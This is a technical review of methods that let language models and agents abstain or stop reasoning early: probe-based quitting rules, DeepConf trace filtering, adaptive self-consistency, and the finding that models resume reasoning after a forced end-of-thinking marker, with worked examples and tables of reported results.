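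In this invented example, a model makes 200 attempts of 400 tokens each. The value is 0.50 before the first token, r is 0.3, and the system can check the value at three points.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Value at 100 tokens | At 200 tokens | At 300 tokens | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 76 |
| Late error | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Recovery | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 12 |
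| Failure | 80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |

The next table compares the quitting rule ("at any checkpoint") with the alternatives. Each right answer counts 1 and each quit counts 0.3.

| When the system can quit | Right answers given | Quits | Average reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or only before the first token | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 80,000 |
| Only at 100 tokens | 80 | 100 | 0.55 | 50,000 |
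| At any checkpoint | 76 | 120 | 0.56 | 48,000 |
| Only at 200 tokens | 92 | 80 | 0.58 | 64,000 |
| Only at 300 tokens | 88 | 100 | 0.59 | 70,000 |
| After the whole answer, if it is wrong | 100 | 100 | 0.65 | 80,000 |

The rule does better than a single check at 100 tokens because it also catches the late errors, but worse than a single check at 200 tokens because it has already stopped the recoveries by then. Stopping the recoveries loses 20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 6 points, and catching the late errors regains only 20 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 2.

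The bottom row of the table shows that the theory's objective leaves out the reason to quit early, which is the 32,000 tokens it saves. The objective has no penalty for waiting, and r is the same no matter when the system quits, so the highest reward comes from writing every answer in full and withholding the wrong ones. In the example, the quitting rule does better than this policy only if the penalty for a full attempt is more than 22.5% of the value of a right answer. Real systems can't always recognise a wrong answer, but Davidov and colleagues concentrate on tasks where software can check the result, and waiting would do best on those tasks.

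Another theorem limits how much reward quitting can add. The value is still at least r one token before it first falls below r, so the gain from quitting can't exceed the drop at that one token. If no token moves the value by more than 0.05 and the system quits partway through 40% of its answers, the average reward rises by at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A system that checks after every token tends to quit when quitting is worth barely more than continuing, so most of the benefit is the tokens saved.

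Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is the best possible way to abstain, but only for a model that already earns the highest possible reward. Such a model gives a right answer whenever one exists. Its value never changes as it writes, so it never has a reason to quit partway. The theorem therefore has little bearing on real models.

### Learning the value from finished traces

Computing the value directly would mean rerunning the model many times from every token. Davidov and colleagues train a probe to estimate it instead:

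1. Let the model answer the training questions in full, and mark each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Record the hidden state of the model's last layer at every token.
3. Label every token in a trace with the mark of its final answer.
4. Train a two-layer neural network to predict the label from the hidden state. If its prediction is v, its loss is −log v for a right answer and −log(1 − v) for a wrong one.

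A probe can learn the success rate even when the first word of a solution gets the same label as the last step, as long as the probe is flexible enough and has enough data. Many traces begin in similar states, and only some of them succeed. If 70 out of 100 such traces end in a right answer, the average loss for a prediction v is −0.7 log v − 0.3 log(1 − v), which is smallest at v = 0.7.

The probe has about 10,000 parameters, so running it at every token adds very little computation. Training it took roughly 10 to 40 hours.

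In their tests, Davidov and colleagues set the threshold from a chosen abstention rate rather than from r. For a rate of 30%, for example, they find the lowest estimate in each of a set of held-out traces and set the threshold so that 30% of these minimums fall below it. On other questions from the same test, the actual abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

This procedure only requires that the probe rank traces correctly. Using r as the threshold would also require calibrated estimates, and the estimates at the moment of quitting were miscalibrated to some degree in every setting. If the probe estimated 0.3 when the true chance was 50%, the system would abandon questions it should finish. Davidov and colleagues had to fit a correction before they could compare rewards, and they acknowledge that the calibration could be improved.

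### Tests on school and competition mathematics

The experiments used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. The school problems came from GSM8K and the competition problems from OlympiadBench. There were three alternatives for comparison: a probe of the same design applied at a single position, asking the model whether it could answer the question, and a version of the model fine-tuned to abstain. Each decision came either before the first token or after a fixed number of tokens (20 on GSM8K and 100 on OlympiadBench).

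These are the selective accuracies on OlympiadBench when the system abstains on 90% of the questions:

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Best prompt-only check | Best check at 100 tokens | Quitting at any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Without the quitting rule, Phi-3-mini solves 16 out of 100 competition problems. With the rule, at an abstention rate of 90%, it answers 10 problems and gets about 6 right, so it loses nearly 10 right answers and avoids about 80 wrong ones. On GSM8K, where both models have an accuracy of 87–88% without the rule, selective accuracy was 92% at an abstention rate of 10% and 99% at 90%.

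The alternatives to the quitting rule may have been weaker than necessary. On GSM8K, when the system abstained on 70% of questions, Phi-3-mini's accuracy on the rest was 97.5% with the quitting rule but 87.1% with the best check at 20 tokens, which was no better than answering everything. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for GPT-4o, a check with an AUROC of 0.65 should have raised accuracy to about 93%, and that AUROC is within the range Lugoloobi and colleagues gave for prompt probes on such problems. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the single-position probe was trained on one hidden state per trace, while the quitting rule's probe was trained on hundreds.

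There is also no comparison between the quitting rule and a check on the finished answer. The rule reads the traces it keeps up to the last token, so its last decisions can use the complete solution. A probe that read only finished solutions might have reached the same selective accuracy, though it would not have saved any tokens.

Quitting partway reportedly saves 63–86% as many tokens as a prompt-only check when both abstain on 10% of questions, and 92–95% as many when both abstain on 90%. These figures are easy to mistake for shares of all tokens. If the declined questions have answers of average length, a prompt-only check that declines 10% of questions saves about 10% of all tokens, so quitting partway would save only about 6–9%. At a 90% abstention rate, it would save about 83–86%. Davidov and colleagues advertise "up to 95% token savings" in their slides without this qualification.

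At an abstention rate of 10%, the system quit on average before the halfway point of the trace, and at 90% it quit within the first 15%.

A probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there, and the reverse transfer was only slightly worse. Random noise in the estimates reduced performance more on OlympiadBench than on GSM8K, but quitting still beat answering everything at every noise level tested.

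Davidov and colleagues also tried the method on toxic text, training on 500 sentence openings and testing on another 500. Claude judged whether each completed sentence was toxic, and the system replaced any sentence it abandoned with a fixed refusal. At an abstention rate of 30%, none of the remaining sentences were toxic. The best alternative, asking the model in advance, needed a rate of 60% to do the same. The result depends on Claude's judgement, and the texts were only a sentence long, so stopping early could save little.

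### How much the extra text adds

Quitting partway improves on checking the prompt alone only if the generated text adds information that the question didn't contain. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training probes before the first token and after every tenth of the trace. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of mathematics problems. Each set was balanced so that half of the answers were right and guessing would score 50%. The "question text" column gives results for BERT, an older language model given only the words of the prompt.

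| Model and problems | Question text | Before the first token | Halfway | At 90% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |
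| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |

In most rows, adding half of the trace to the question barely improves the probe's predictions. The predictions for Mistral on algebra improve sharply at the end because its failed solutions often finish by stating that none of the options fits, which BERT also detects.

Davidov and colleagues argue that such averages are flat because different traces go wrong at different points, so no single position is informative for all of them. That fits their own results, but Afzal and colleagues' set-up also favours the early probes. They generated text with no randomness, so the outcome was fixed once the model had read the question. With ordinary sampling, the outcome depends partly on tokens the model hasn't drawn yet, so waiting should help more. Afzal and colleagues also capped answers at 512 tokens, while Llama's olympiad solutions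 averaged 402, so the early probes may partly have predicted which solutions would reach that limit.

### Longer reasoning traces

Neither model in *Knowing When to Quit* is a reasoning model, and Phi-3-mini can handle only about 4,000 tokens. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method on models whose traces run to many thousands of tokens, and counted every abstention as a wrong answer. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies and token counts.

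| Model and test | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy with quitting | Right answers lost | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Omni-Math | 54.5% | 41.4% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 54.0% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 50.9% | 32.1% | 37% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Omni-Math | 44.4% | 29.9% | 33% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, law-school logic | 30.4% | 4.3% | 86% | 75% |

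Skipping questions at random would reduce right answers and tokens by the same proportion. The quitting rule does clearly better than that on mathematics, only slightly better on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and worse on the law-school logic questions. These figures suggest that the probe doesn't carry over from mathematics to other kinds of reasoning. Davidov and colleagues found good transfer, but only between two sets of mathematics problems.

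The test disadvantages the method in two ways. First, it scores an abstention as a wrong answer, which sets r = 0, and a system with r = 0 should never quit. Selective accuracy may well have risen, but the scores don't show it. Second, Zhou and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and a different threshold might have given the quitting rule a better balance. Neither point explains why the quitting rule did worse than random skipping on the logic questions.

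### What the fallback is worth

If the system abstains on a share α of questions and has selective accuracy S on the rest, its average reward is

$$J=\alpha r+(1-\alpha)S$$

If the fallback scores an average of r per question, Phi-3-mini with a fallback scores 0.9r + 0.064 on OlympiadBench at an abstention rate of 90%. This is better than answering every question, which scores 0.16, if r is above about 0.11. It is also better than sending every question straight to the fallback, which scores r, if r is below 0.64. For Qwen2.5-7B, quitting is the best of the three options if r is between about 0.38 and 0.91. A fallback that is more accurate than the small model's most confident answers should get all the questions, unless it is too expensive.

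The value of r should therefore account for the cost of the fallback. Suppose a stronger model correctly answers 70% of the questions passed to it, and running it costs 0.2 times the value of a right answer. Then r is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The stronger model's accuracy should also be measured on the questions that the small model abandons. These are probably harder than average, so using a score from a general test would make r too high.

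Quitting early reduces the small model's token count but can raise the total cost if a stronger model then answers. If the small model quits after 100 of 400 tokens, it saves 300 tokens. But if the stronger model then writes 1,000 tokens at ten times the price per token, the total cost is about 25 times what it would have been if the small model had finished. Quitting does save money if the finished answer would have failed a check and gone to the stronger model anyway.

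A fixed r also doesn't account for how much work remains. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that a nearly solved question can be worth finishing even at moderate confidence. With a penalty per token, as in the earlier scoring example, the threshold would fall as fewer tokens remained. Zhou and colleagues' training objective does penalize token use, and it adds a penalty for failed attempts that can grow with their length.

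### Stopping agents that are likely to fail

An agent works in rounds, in which the model takes an action, such as a search or a click, and the environment responds. A failing agent can go on for many rounds, so an early warning can save more computation than it would on a single answer. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tested early warnings in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe uses the model's hidden state to estimate the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds the threshold for that round, the system stops the run.

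The user sets a target recall instead of r. Recall is the share of otherwise successful runs that the system lets finish. A run has to pass every check, so the losses can add up. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass between 96% and 98%. Ruan and colleagues tried 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted losses among the six rounds. They kept the division that saved the most tokens on validation runs while keeping recall at least two points above the target. The table shows the share of all generated tokens that this division saved on test runs.

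| Environment and model | Best single check, 90% recall | Six checks, 90% recall | Six checks, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 35% | 17% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 30% | 47% | 27% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 25% | 14% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8% | 55% | 42% |

The six checks help most when failure becomes predictable only in later rounds. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe's AUROC was only 0.59 after the first round but 0.90 after the third. At 90% recall, an agent that used to succeed on half its tasks would succeed on 45%. The standard deviation of the savings across random splits of the data was as high as 17 points.

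The probe did better than a monitor that used only token probabilities, text length and error messages. At 95% recall, the probe saved 42% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens in WebShop, compared with 10% for the simpler monitor. Ruan and colleagues didn't test a language model that reads the whole record of a run, which would be a stronger baseline but would require extra computation.

For a formal guarantee, they freeze the thresholds and test them on new runs. If all n successful runs among these pass every check, the true recall is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. A sample with 114 successful runs is enough to certify at most 97.4% recall, and certifying 99% requires 299. The savings in the table rely on the two-point margin, without this extra test. Where success is rare, there are few successful runs for calibration. In ALFWorld, a harder simulation of household tasks, the method saved 11%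 of tokens with Qwen2.5-7B at the 95% target and only 1–4% with Qwen3-1.7B.

Agents can also predict failure themselves, without access to hidden states. In *BAGEN* (2026), the agent estimates at each turn whether it can still finish the task, and the system stops the run when the agent predicts that it can't. This saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. The saving across all runs is smaller because successful runs also use tokens.

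*Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a separate predictor and stops a run when the predictor gives either success or failure a probability above 90%. On two tests of agents that use tools, this stopped 45% and 37% of runs early and saved 20% and 16% of the generation steps. The predictions were right 84% and 90% of the time, so the predictor was overconfident on the first test. Stopping a run because it will probably succeed is useful for scoring agents, but it leaves a user's task unfinished.

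A failed run may still contain useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) cites an analysis in which 54.9% of failed coding runs had stayed close to a process known to work. The paper's system stops a run that looks likely to fail and has the same agent try again, keeping its earlier edits. How useful it is to restart depends on how good those edits are, so it changes during the run.

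## Cutting off weak attempts when a question is sampled many times

Self-consistency samples many reasoning traces for the same question and returns the most common final answer. The right answer can win with only 40% of the traces if no single wrong answer is as common. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, sampling more traces makes the method more likely to return that wrong answer.

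Token use grows in proportion to the number of traces, while the gain in accuracy levels off. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% by voting over 512 traces per question. The 30 problems took 277 million tokens, or about 9 million each, compared with an average of 18,000 for a single trace.

### Ending the sampling once the vote is settled

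Adaptive-Consistency, a method from *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), draws one trace at a time and stops when the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out the rule. If the top two answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the leader's long-run share of the votes between them, θ, has the distribution

$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(v_1+1,\;v_2+1)$$

Sampling stops when the estimated probability that the leading answer would win a majority if sampling continued passes a threshold. At a threshold of 95%, four votes to none is enough, but if one vote goes to another answer, the leading answer needs six. Across 17 datasets, the method used between a quarter and a half as many samples as drawing a fixed number for every question, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1% on average.

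Early-stopping self-consistency (ESC), from *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024), draws traces in small batches and stops after the first batch in which all the answers agree. Neither ESC nor Adaptive-Consistency shortens individual traces. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that in methods like Adaptive-Consistency, a trace that has started must run to the end, even when its later text is useless.

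### How DeepConf cuts a trace

DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, also stops weak traces partway. Its signal is token confidence, which it computes at each position i from the probabilities of the k most likely tokens:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

A high value means that the model has put nearly all the probability on one token, which makes the alternatives very improbable. With k = 4, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 3.5, and four equal probabilities give 1.4. (The code for DeepConf requests 20 candidates.)

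DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of the last 2,048 tokens, and a trace's score is its lowest window average. An average over the whole trace could hide a passage where the reasoning broke down, and nobody can compute it until the trace ends. The online procedure has six steps:

1. Generate 16 warm-up traces in full and score them.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the weakest trace worth keeping. The aggressive setting, DeepConf-low, keeps the top 10% of traces, and the conservative setting, DeepConf-high, keeps the top 90%.
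3. Remove the warm-up traces that score below the threshold from the vote.
4. Start new traces, and cut each one as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. A trace that the system cuts has no vote.
5. Give each finished trace a vote weighted by its score.
6. Before each new trace, check the leading answer's share of the total weight. Stop if it is at least 95%, or if the number of traces has reached the budget.

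This invented example has five warm-up traces, keeps the top three and has a budget of eight. A full trace takes 20,000 tokens. The answers in brackets are those that F and H would have given.

| Trace | Lowest window average | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm-up) | 17.0 | 120 | votes |
| B (warm-up) | 16.6 | 60 | votes |
| C (warm-up) | 16.2 | 120 | votes and sets the threshold |
| D (warm-up) | 15.1 | 60 | removed |
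| E (warm-up) | 14.2 | 60 | removed |
| F | under 16.2 at 6,000 tokens | (60) | cut |
| G | 16.8 | 120 | votes |
| H | under 16.2 at 3,000 tokens | (60) | cut |

After the warm-up, the answer 120 has 33.2 of the total weight of 49.8, or 67%. Trace G raises its share to 75%, still short of 95%, so the system uses its whole budget and returns 120. It writes 129,000 tokens instead of 160,000. A plain vote over eight full traces would have returned 60, by five votes to three.

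The weights make little difference because the scores are so close together. In Fu and colleagues' results, a plain majority vote and a vote weighted by the lowest window average both averaged 83.0% over 23 combinations of model and test. Keeping only the top 10% of traces raised the average to 84.4%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the filter. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test with a plain vote, using eight samples per question. None was significantly better, but the paper did not test filtering.

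### Accuracy and token savings

Fu and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and 2025 and on two other mathematics competitions from 2025, HMMT and BRUMO. They also tested three of the models on GPQA-Diamond. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

The offline version finishes all 512 traces before filtering them, so it saves no tokens, but it can use signals from the end of a trace. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens gave GPT-OSS-120B a score of 99.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote. The online version scored 97.9% and used 84.7% fewer tokens. The paper's abstract gives the 99.9% and the 84.7% in one sentence, but they come from different versions.

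These are some of the online results with a budget of 512 traces:

| Model and test | Plain vote | Conservative: accuracy | Tokens saved | Aggressive: accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 59% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.8% | 70.0% | 24% | 77.6% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 72.5% | 72.4% | 30% | 71.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 82.8% | 28% | 78.1% | 53% |
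| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 63.4% | 63.6% | 19% | 64.5% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.8% | 93.0% | 32% | 92.0% | 76% |

Across all 23 combinations, the aggressive setting saved 44–85% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, though it lowered accuracy on seven. The conservative setting saved 17–59% and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.9 points.

The plain vote in this comparison always uses all 512 traces, so the savings include those from ending the sampling early. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, cutting weak traces saved 30% of the tokens in the aggressive setting and only 3% in the conservative one. Also ending the sampling early, under the 95% rule, raised these savings to 67% and 56%. Nearly all of conservative DeepConf's savings in that test therefore came from stopping the sampling early, which is the idea behind Adaptive-Consistency. A plain vote that also stops early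 would have been a fairer baseline.

There is less evidence outside mathematics and science. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that the best DeepConf variant scored 43.8% on a test of web browsing, compared with 43.2% for majority voting. DeepConf also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

### When the most confident traces are wrong

The filter works the same way regardless of which answer is right. If the right answer in the example had been 60, the same steps would have turned a correct majority of five to three into a wrong one of three to one. When the majority is already wrong and its traces are more confident, the filter mostly removes traces that disagree with the majority. The wrong answer's share can then pass 95%, which ends the sampling early. Agreement among the remaining traces would be a poor signal for deciding whether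 to abstain here, because the filter produced much of that agreement.

Fu and colleagues found that stricter offline filtering lowered the best accuracy of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. It was 82.7% when they kept the top 90% of traces, 79.5% with the top 50% and 77.9% with the top 10%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT dropped more, from 92.9% to 80.3%, when they kept the 10% of traces with the highest average confidence. They attribute such losses to confidence concentrating on a wrong answer.

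Althoubi's experiments suggest that reasoning makes wrong majorities more likely on the questions a model still gets wrong. Althoubi turned reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 14% to 26% for Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. It also reduced errors, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the vote's accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems tested, and that agreement between samples did not show which ones.

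Cutting off traces very early would save the most tokens, but early confidence is a poor predictor of whether a trace will be right. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong Qwen3 traces at the start. A gap appeared at around 2,000 tokens and widened until about 12,000. In *CoRefine*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) found slightly higher confidence in wrong traces than in right ones over the first 30% of their length. When Fu and colleagues kept the 10% of traces with the highest confidence over their first tenth, average accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.9%.

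### Fewer tokens can take longer

Total tokens largely determine how much computation a system uses, but latency is how long the user waits. If 64 traces run at once on enough hardware, the wait depends on the longest trace. If they run one after another, it depends on their sum. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, therefore also count sequential tokens, the longest chain that a system must generate in order. Their averages for Qwen3-8B on three competitions were:

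| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Sequential tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 traces at once | 68.6% | 1,101,000 | 32,000 |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 68.6% | 399,000 | 399,000 |
| ESC, in batches of eight | 68.6% | 772,000 | 134,000 |
| Parallel-Probe | 68.5% | 825,000 | 22,000 |

Adaptive-Consistency used 64% fewer tokens, but its longest chain was more than 12 times as long.

DeepConf also has to wait for its slowest warm-up trace to finish before it can set a threshold, and its 95% rule checks the vote before each new trace. A system can drop that rule and run all the remaining traces at once, but it then loses the rule's savings. Fu and colleagues simulated each run by drawing from 4,096 stored traces per problem, and they counted tokens rather than measuring time.

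Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, timed the aggressive setting on one graphics processor, with 16 warm-up traces followed by 48 more. The setting used fewer tokens than a plain vote in all 15 comparisons. Latency fell by 31–42% on competition mathematics but rose in six of the nine comparisons on science, code and logic. For example, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, generated 47% fewer tokens on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond but took 19% longer.

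Cutting traces saved time on mathematics partly because it frees memory for traces that are waiting to run. The key-value caches of 64 long traces don't fit on one processor, so some traces have to wait for others to finish. In one setup, this waiting made up about 40% of the latency. Liang and colleagues' own method, STEP, scores traces with a probe and cuts the weakest one whenever memory is full. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, it generated 34% more tokens than DeepConf but finished in 675 seconds, compared with 933 for DeepConf.

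Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTempo*, report much worse results with only 16 traces. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on AIME 2026, conservative DeepConf used 56% fewer tokens than a plain vote but took 451 seconds instead of 251, and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 68.3%, below the 72.3% scored by a single trace. DeepConf's standard warm-up alone takes 16 traces, so this experiment doesn't test the method as Fu and colleagues designed it, but the results are a reason not to use it with few traces.

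### Stopping all the traces together

Another way to save both tokens and time is to run every trace at once and stop them all when the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets a trial answer from each running trace every 2,048 tokens and estimates the chance that the trace will change its answer. Suppose the leading answer has 300 votes out of 512 and its nearest rival has 150, a lead of 150. If 200 of the leader's traces are still running, each with a 20% chance of changing, about 40 will change. In the worst case they all switch to the rival, which shrinks the lead by 80. Allowing for more changes than expected, at a 5% risk of error, adds 61. The total of 141 is less than the lead, so the system can stop. With a 25% chance of changing, the total would be 161 and the system would have to continue.

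This rule guarantees only that the early result probably matches the full vote, which may be wrong. The guarantee assumes that the chances of changing are exact and that traces change independently. It doesn't cover the version Chen and colleagues tested, which estimates the chances and leaves out the allowance. In simulated runs of 512 traces, that version used 25–47% fewer tokens than a plain vote, and adding it to DeepConf without the 95% rule cut token use by 14–29%. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points.

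Parallel-Probe uses a simpler rule, stopping generation when the majority answer has stayed the same for several checks. Chen and colleagues tested it with checks further apart than in the original method, so they had to adapt its settings. With the adapted settings, it cut DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT from 70% to 35%. On one problem, 89% of the traces first favoured a wrong answer that the vote later overturned. The original settings preserved accuracy but saved at most 4% of the tokens.

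The evidence on latency is more direct for ParaTempo, because Zhang and colleagues timed it. ParaTempo drops traces whose trial answers keep shifting, stops those whose answers have settled but still counts their votes, and starts new branches from promising traces. Compared with a plain vote over 16 traces, it reduced average latency by 22–32% and tokens by 18–30%, but average accuracy was about one point lower with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and four points lower with GPT-OSS-20B.

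## Whether a forced stop saves what it appears to save

The previous sections compare methods by the tokens they save. When a method cuts a reasoning trace short, the saving depends on what the model does after the cut. Many systems insert the marker that closes the model's thinking, then let the model write its answer.

In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models often keep reasoning after a forced stop. One MATH-500 problem asks which of five equations in x has the largest solution. After an early stop, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B began its answer with "Wait, hold on" and went back to comparing the equations. It took 2,370 tokens to give the right option. In runs like this, the model resumes its reasoning inside the answer, writes the closing ‹/think› marker a second time, and then gives its final answer.

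The inserted marker makes some continuations more likely, but it doesn't force the model to stop thinking. When the model writes the marker itself, it has usually finished a line of thought. In full traces on MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B boxed a final answer just before the marker 78% of the time. In the runs where the model resumed reasoning after DEER stopped it, it never boxed an answer before the inserted marker, but it boxed one just before the second marker 93% of the time.

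### How often reasoning resumes

Koh and colleagues tested four open models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. They used two stopping methods described earlier, DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and Dynasor, which stops when successive trial answers agree. These are the shares of runs in which the model wrote the closing marker again, averaged over the five tests:

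| Model | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since two of the models have 14 billion parameters. The rate also depends on the questions. Under DEER, the rate for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ranged from 9.6% on school word problems to 57.5% on AMC, a mathematics competition. The averages include runs that DEER never cut short. In the runs it did cut short, QwQ-32B wrote a second marker 45.6% of the time.

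No model wrote a second marker after ending its reasoning by itself. After a forced stop, models wrote one more often when more of the reasoning had been removed. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, the rate was low when DEER removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths.

The text before the second marker looks like the reasoning the stop was supposed to remove. Across 168 such runs, its length correlated with the number of reasoning tokens DEER had cut (correlation 0.67). On AIME problems, R1-Distill-14B typically wrote 4,674 tokens and 22 "Waits" before the second marker, and 463 tokens and no "Waits" after it.

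Answers with a second marker were usually more than twice as long as answers without one. For QwQ-32B on MATH-500, the median length was 2,451 tokens with a second marker and 278 without. Harder questions could have caused some of this difference, but it was just as large among the questions that QwQ-32B solved when it reasoned in full.

### Counting the answer as well as the trace

Suppose a model normally writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and a stopping rule cuts the reasoning in half but uses 200 tokens on trial answers. After the stop, the model answers normally on 60 of 100 questions, but on the other 40 it writes another 2,000 tokens of reasoning inside its answer.

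| | Reasoning | Trial answers | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 5,000 | 0 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Stopped, answers normally | 2,500 | 200 | 500 | 3,200 |
| Stopped, resumes reasoning | 2,500 | 200 | 2,500 | 5,200 |
| Average with early stopping | 2,500 | 200 | 1,300 | 4,000 |

The forced stop makes the reasoning section 50% shorter but saves only 27% of the system's tokens. On the 40 questions where the model resumes reasoning after the stop, the saving is about 5%.

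The gap is even larger for some of the real models. The savings in the next table are calculated from Koh and colleagues' average token counts for each section.

| Model and method | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, stopped early | Reasoning tokens saved | Reasoning and answer tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DEER | 51.7% | 42.5% | 26% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, Dynasor | 51.7% | 43.2% | 48% | 36% |
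| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 83.5% | 82.9% | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor | 83.5% | 73.3% | 64% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-14B, DEER | 76.9% | 73.3% | 22% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-14B, Dynasor | 76.9% | 74.0% | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 83.1% | 83.2% | 44% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B, Dynasor | 83.1% | 84.2% | 57% | 25% |

DEER reduced QwQ-32B's total token count by only 9%. It appeared to remove 44% of the reasoning with no loss of accuracy, but the average answer grew from 636 to 2,282 tokens. Some of the accuracy probably survived because the model did the missing reasoning in its answer. The true savings may differ somewhat from these figures. The stopped runs had a higher limit on answer length than the full ones, which makes the savings look smaller, and the token counts don't seem to include trial answers, which makes the savings look larger.

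The rate of second markers understates the problem for Qwen3-14B. Under Dynasor, this model wrote a second marker in only 2.8% of runs, yet its average answer more than doubled, from 822 to 1,786 tokens. When Koh and colleagues gave it an empty trace, it wrote answers of 2,903 tokens and never wrote a second marker. It seems able to work through a problem in the answer section without marking that work as thinking. Under DEER, 70 of its answers contained the word "Wait", but only 27 of those also contained a second marker.

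### An experiment on attention

To compute each new token, a model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next. Koh and colleagues suspected that models resumed reasoning because they gave the inserted marker too little weight. They tested this by adding a constant α to the marker's score throughout the answer. If the marker's original weight is A, its new weight is

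$$A'=\frac{A\,e^{\alpha}}{1-A+A\,e^{\alpha}}$$

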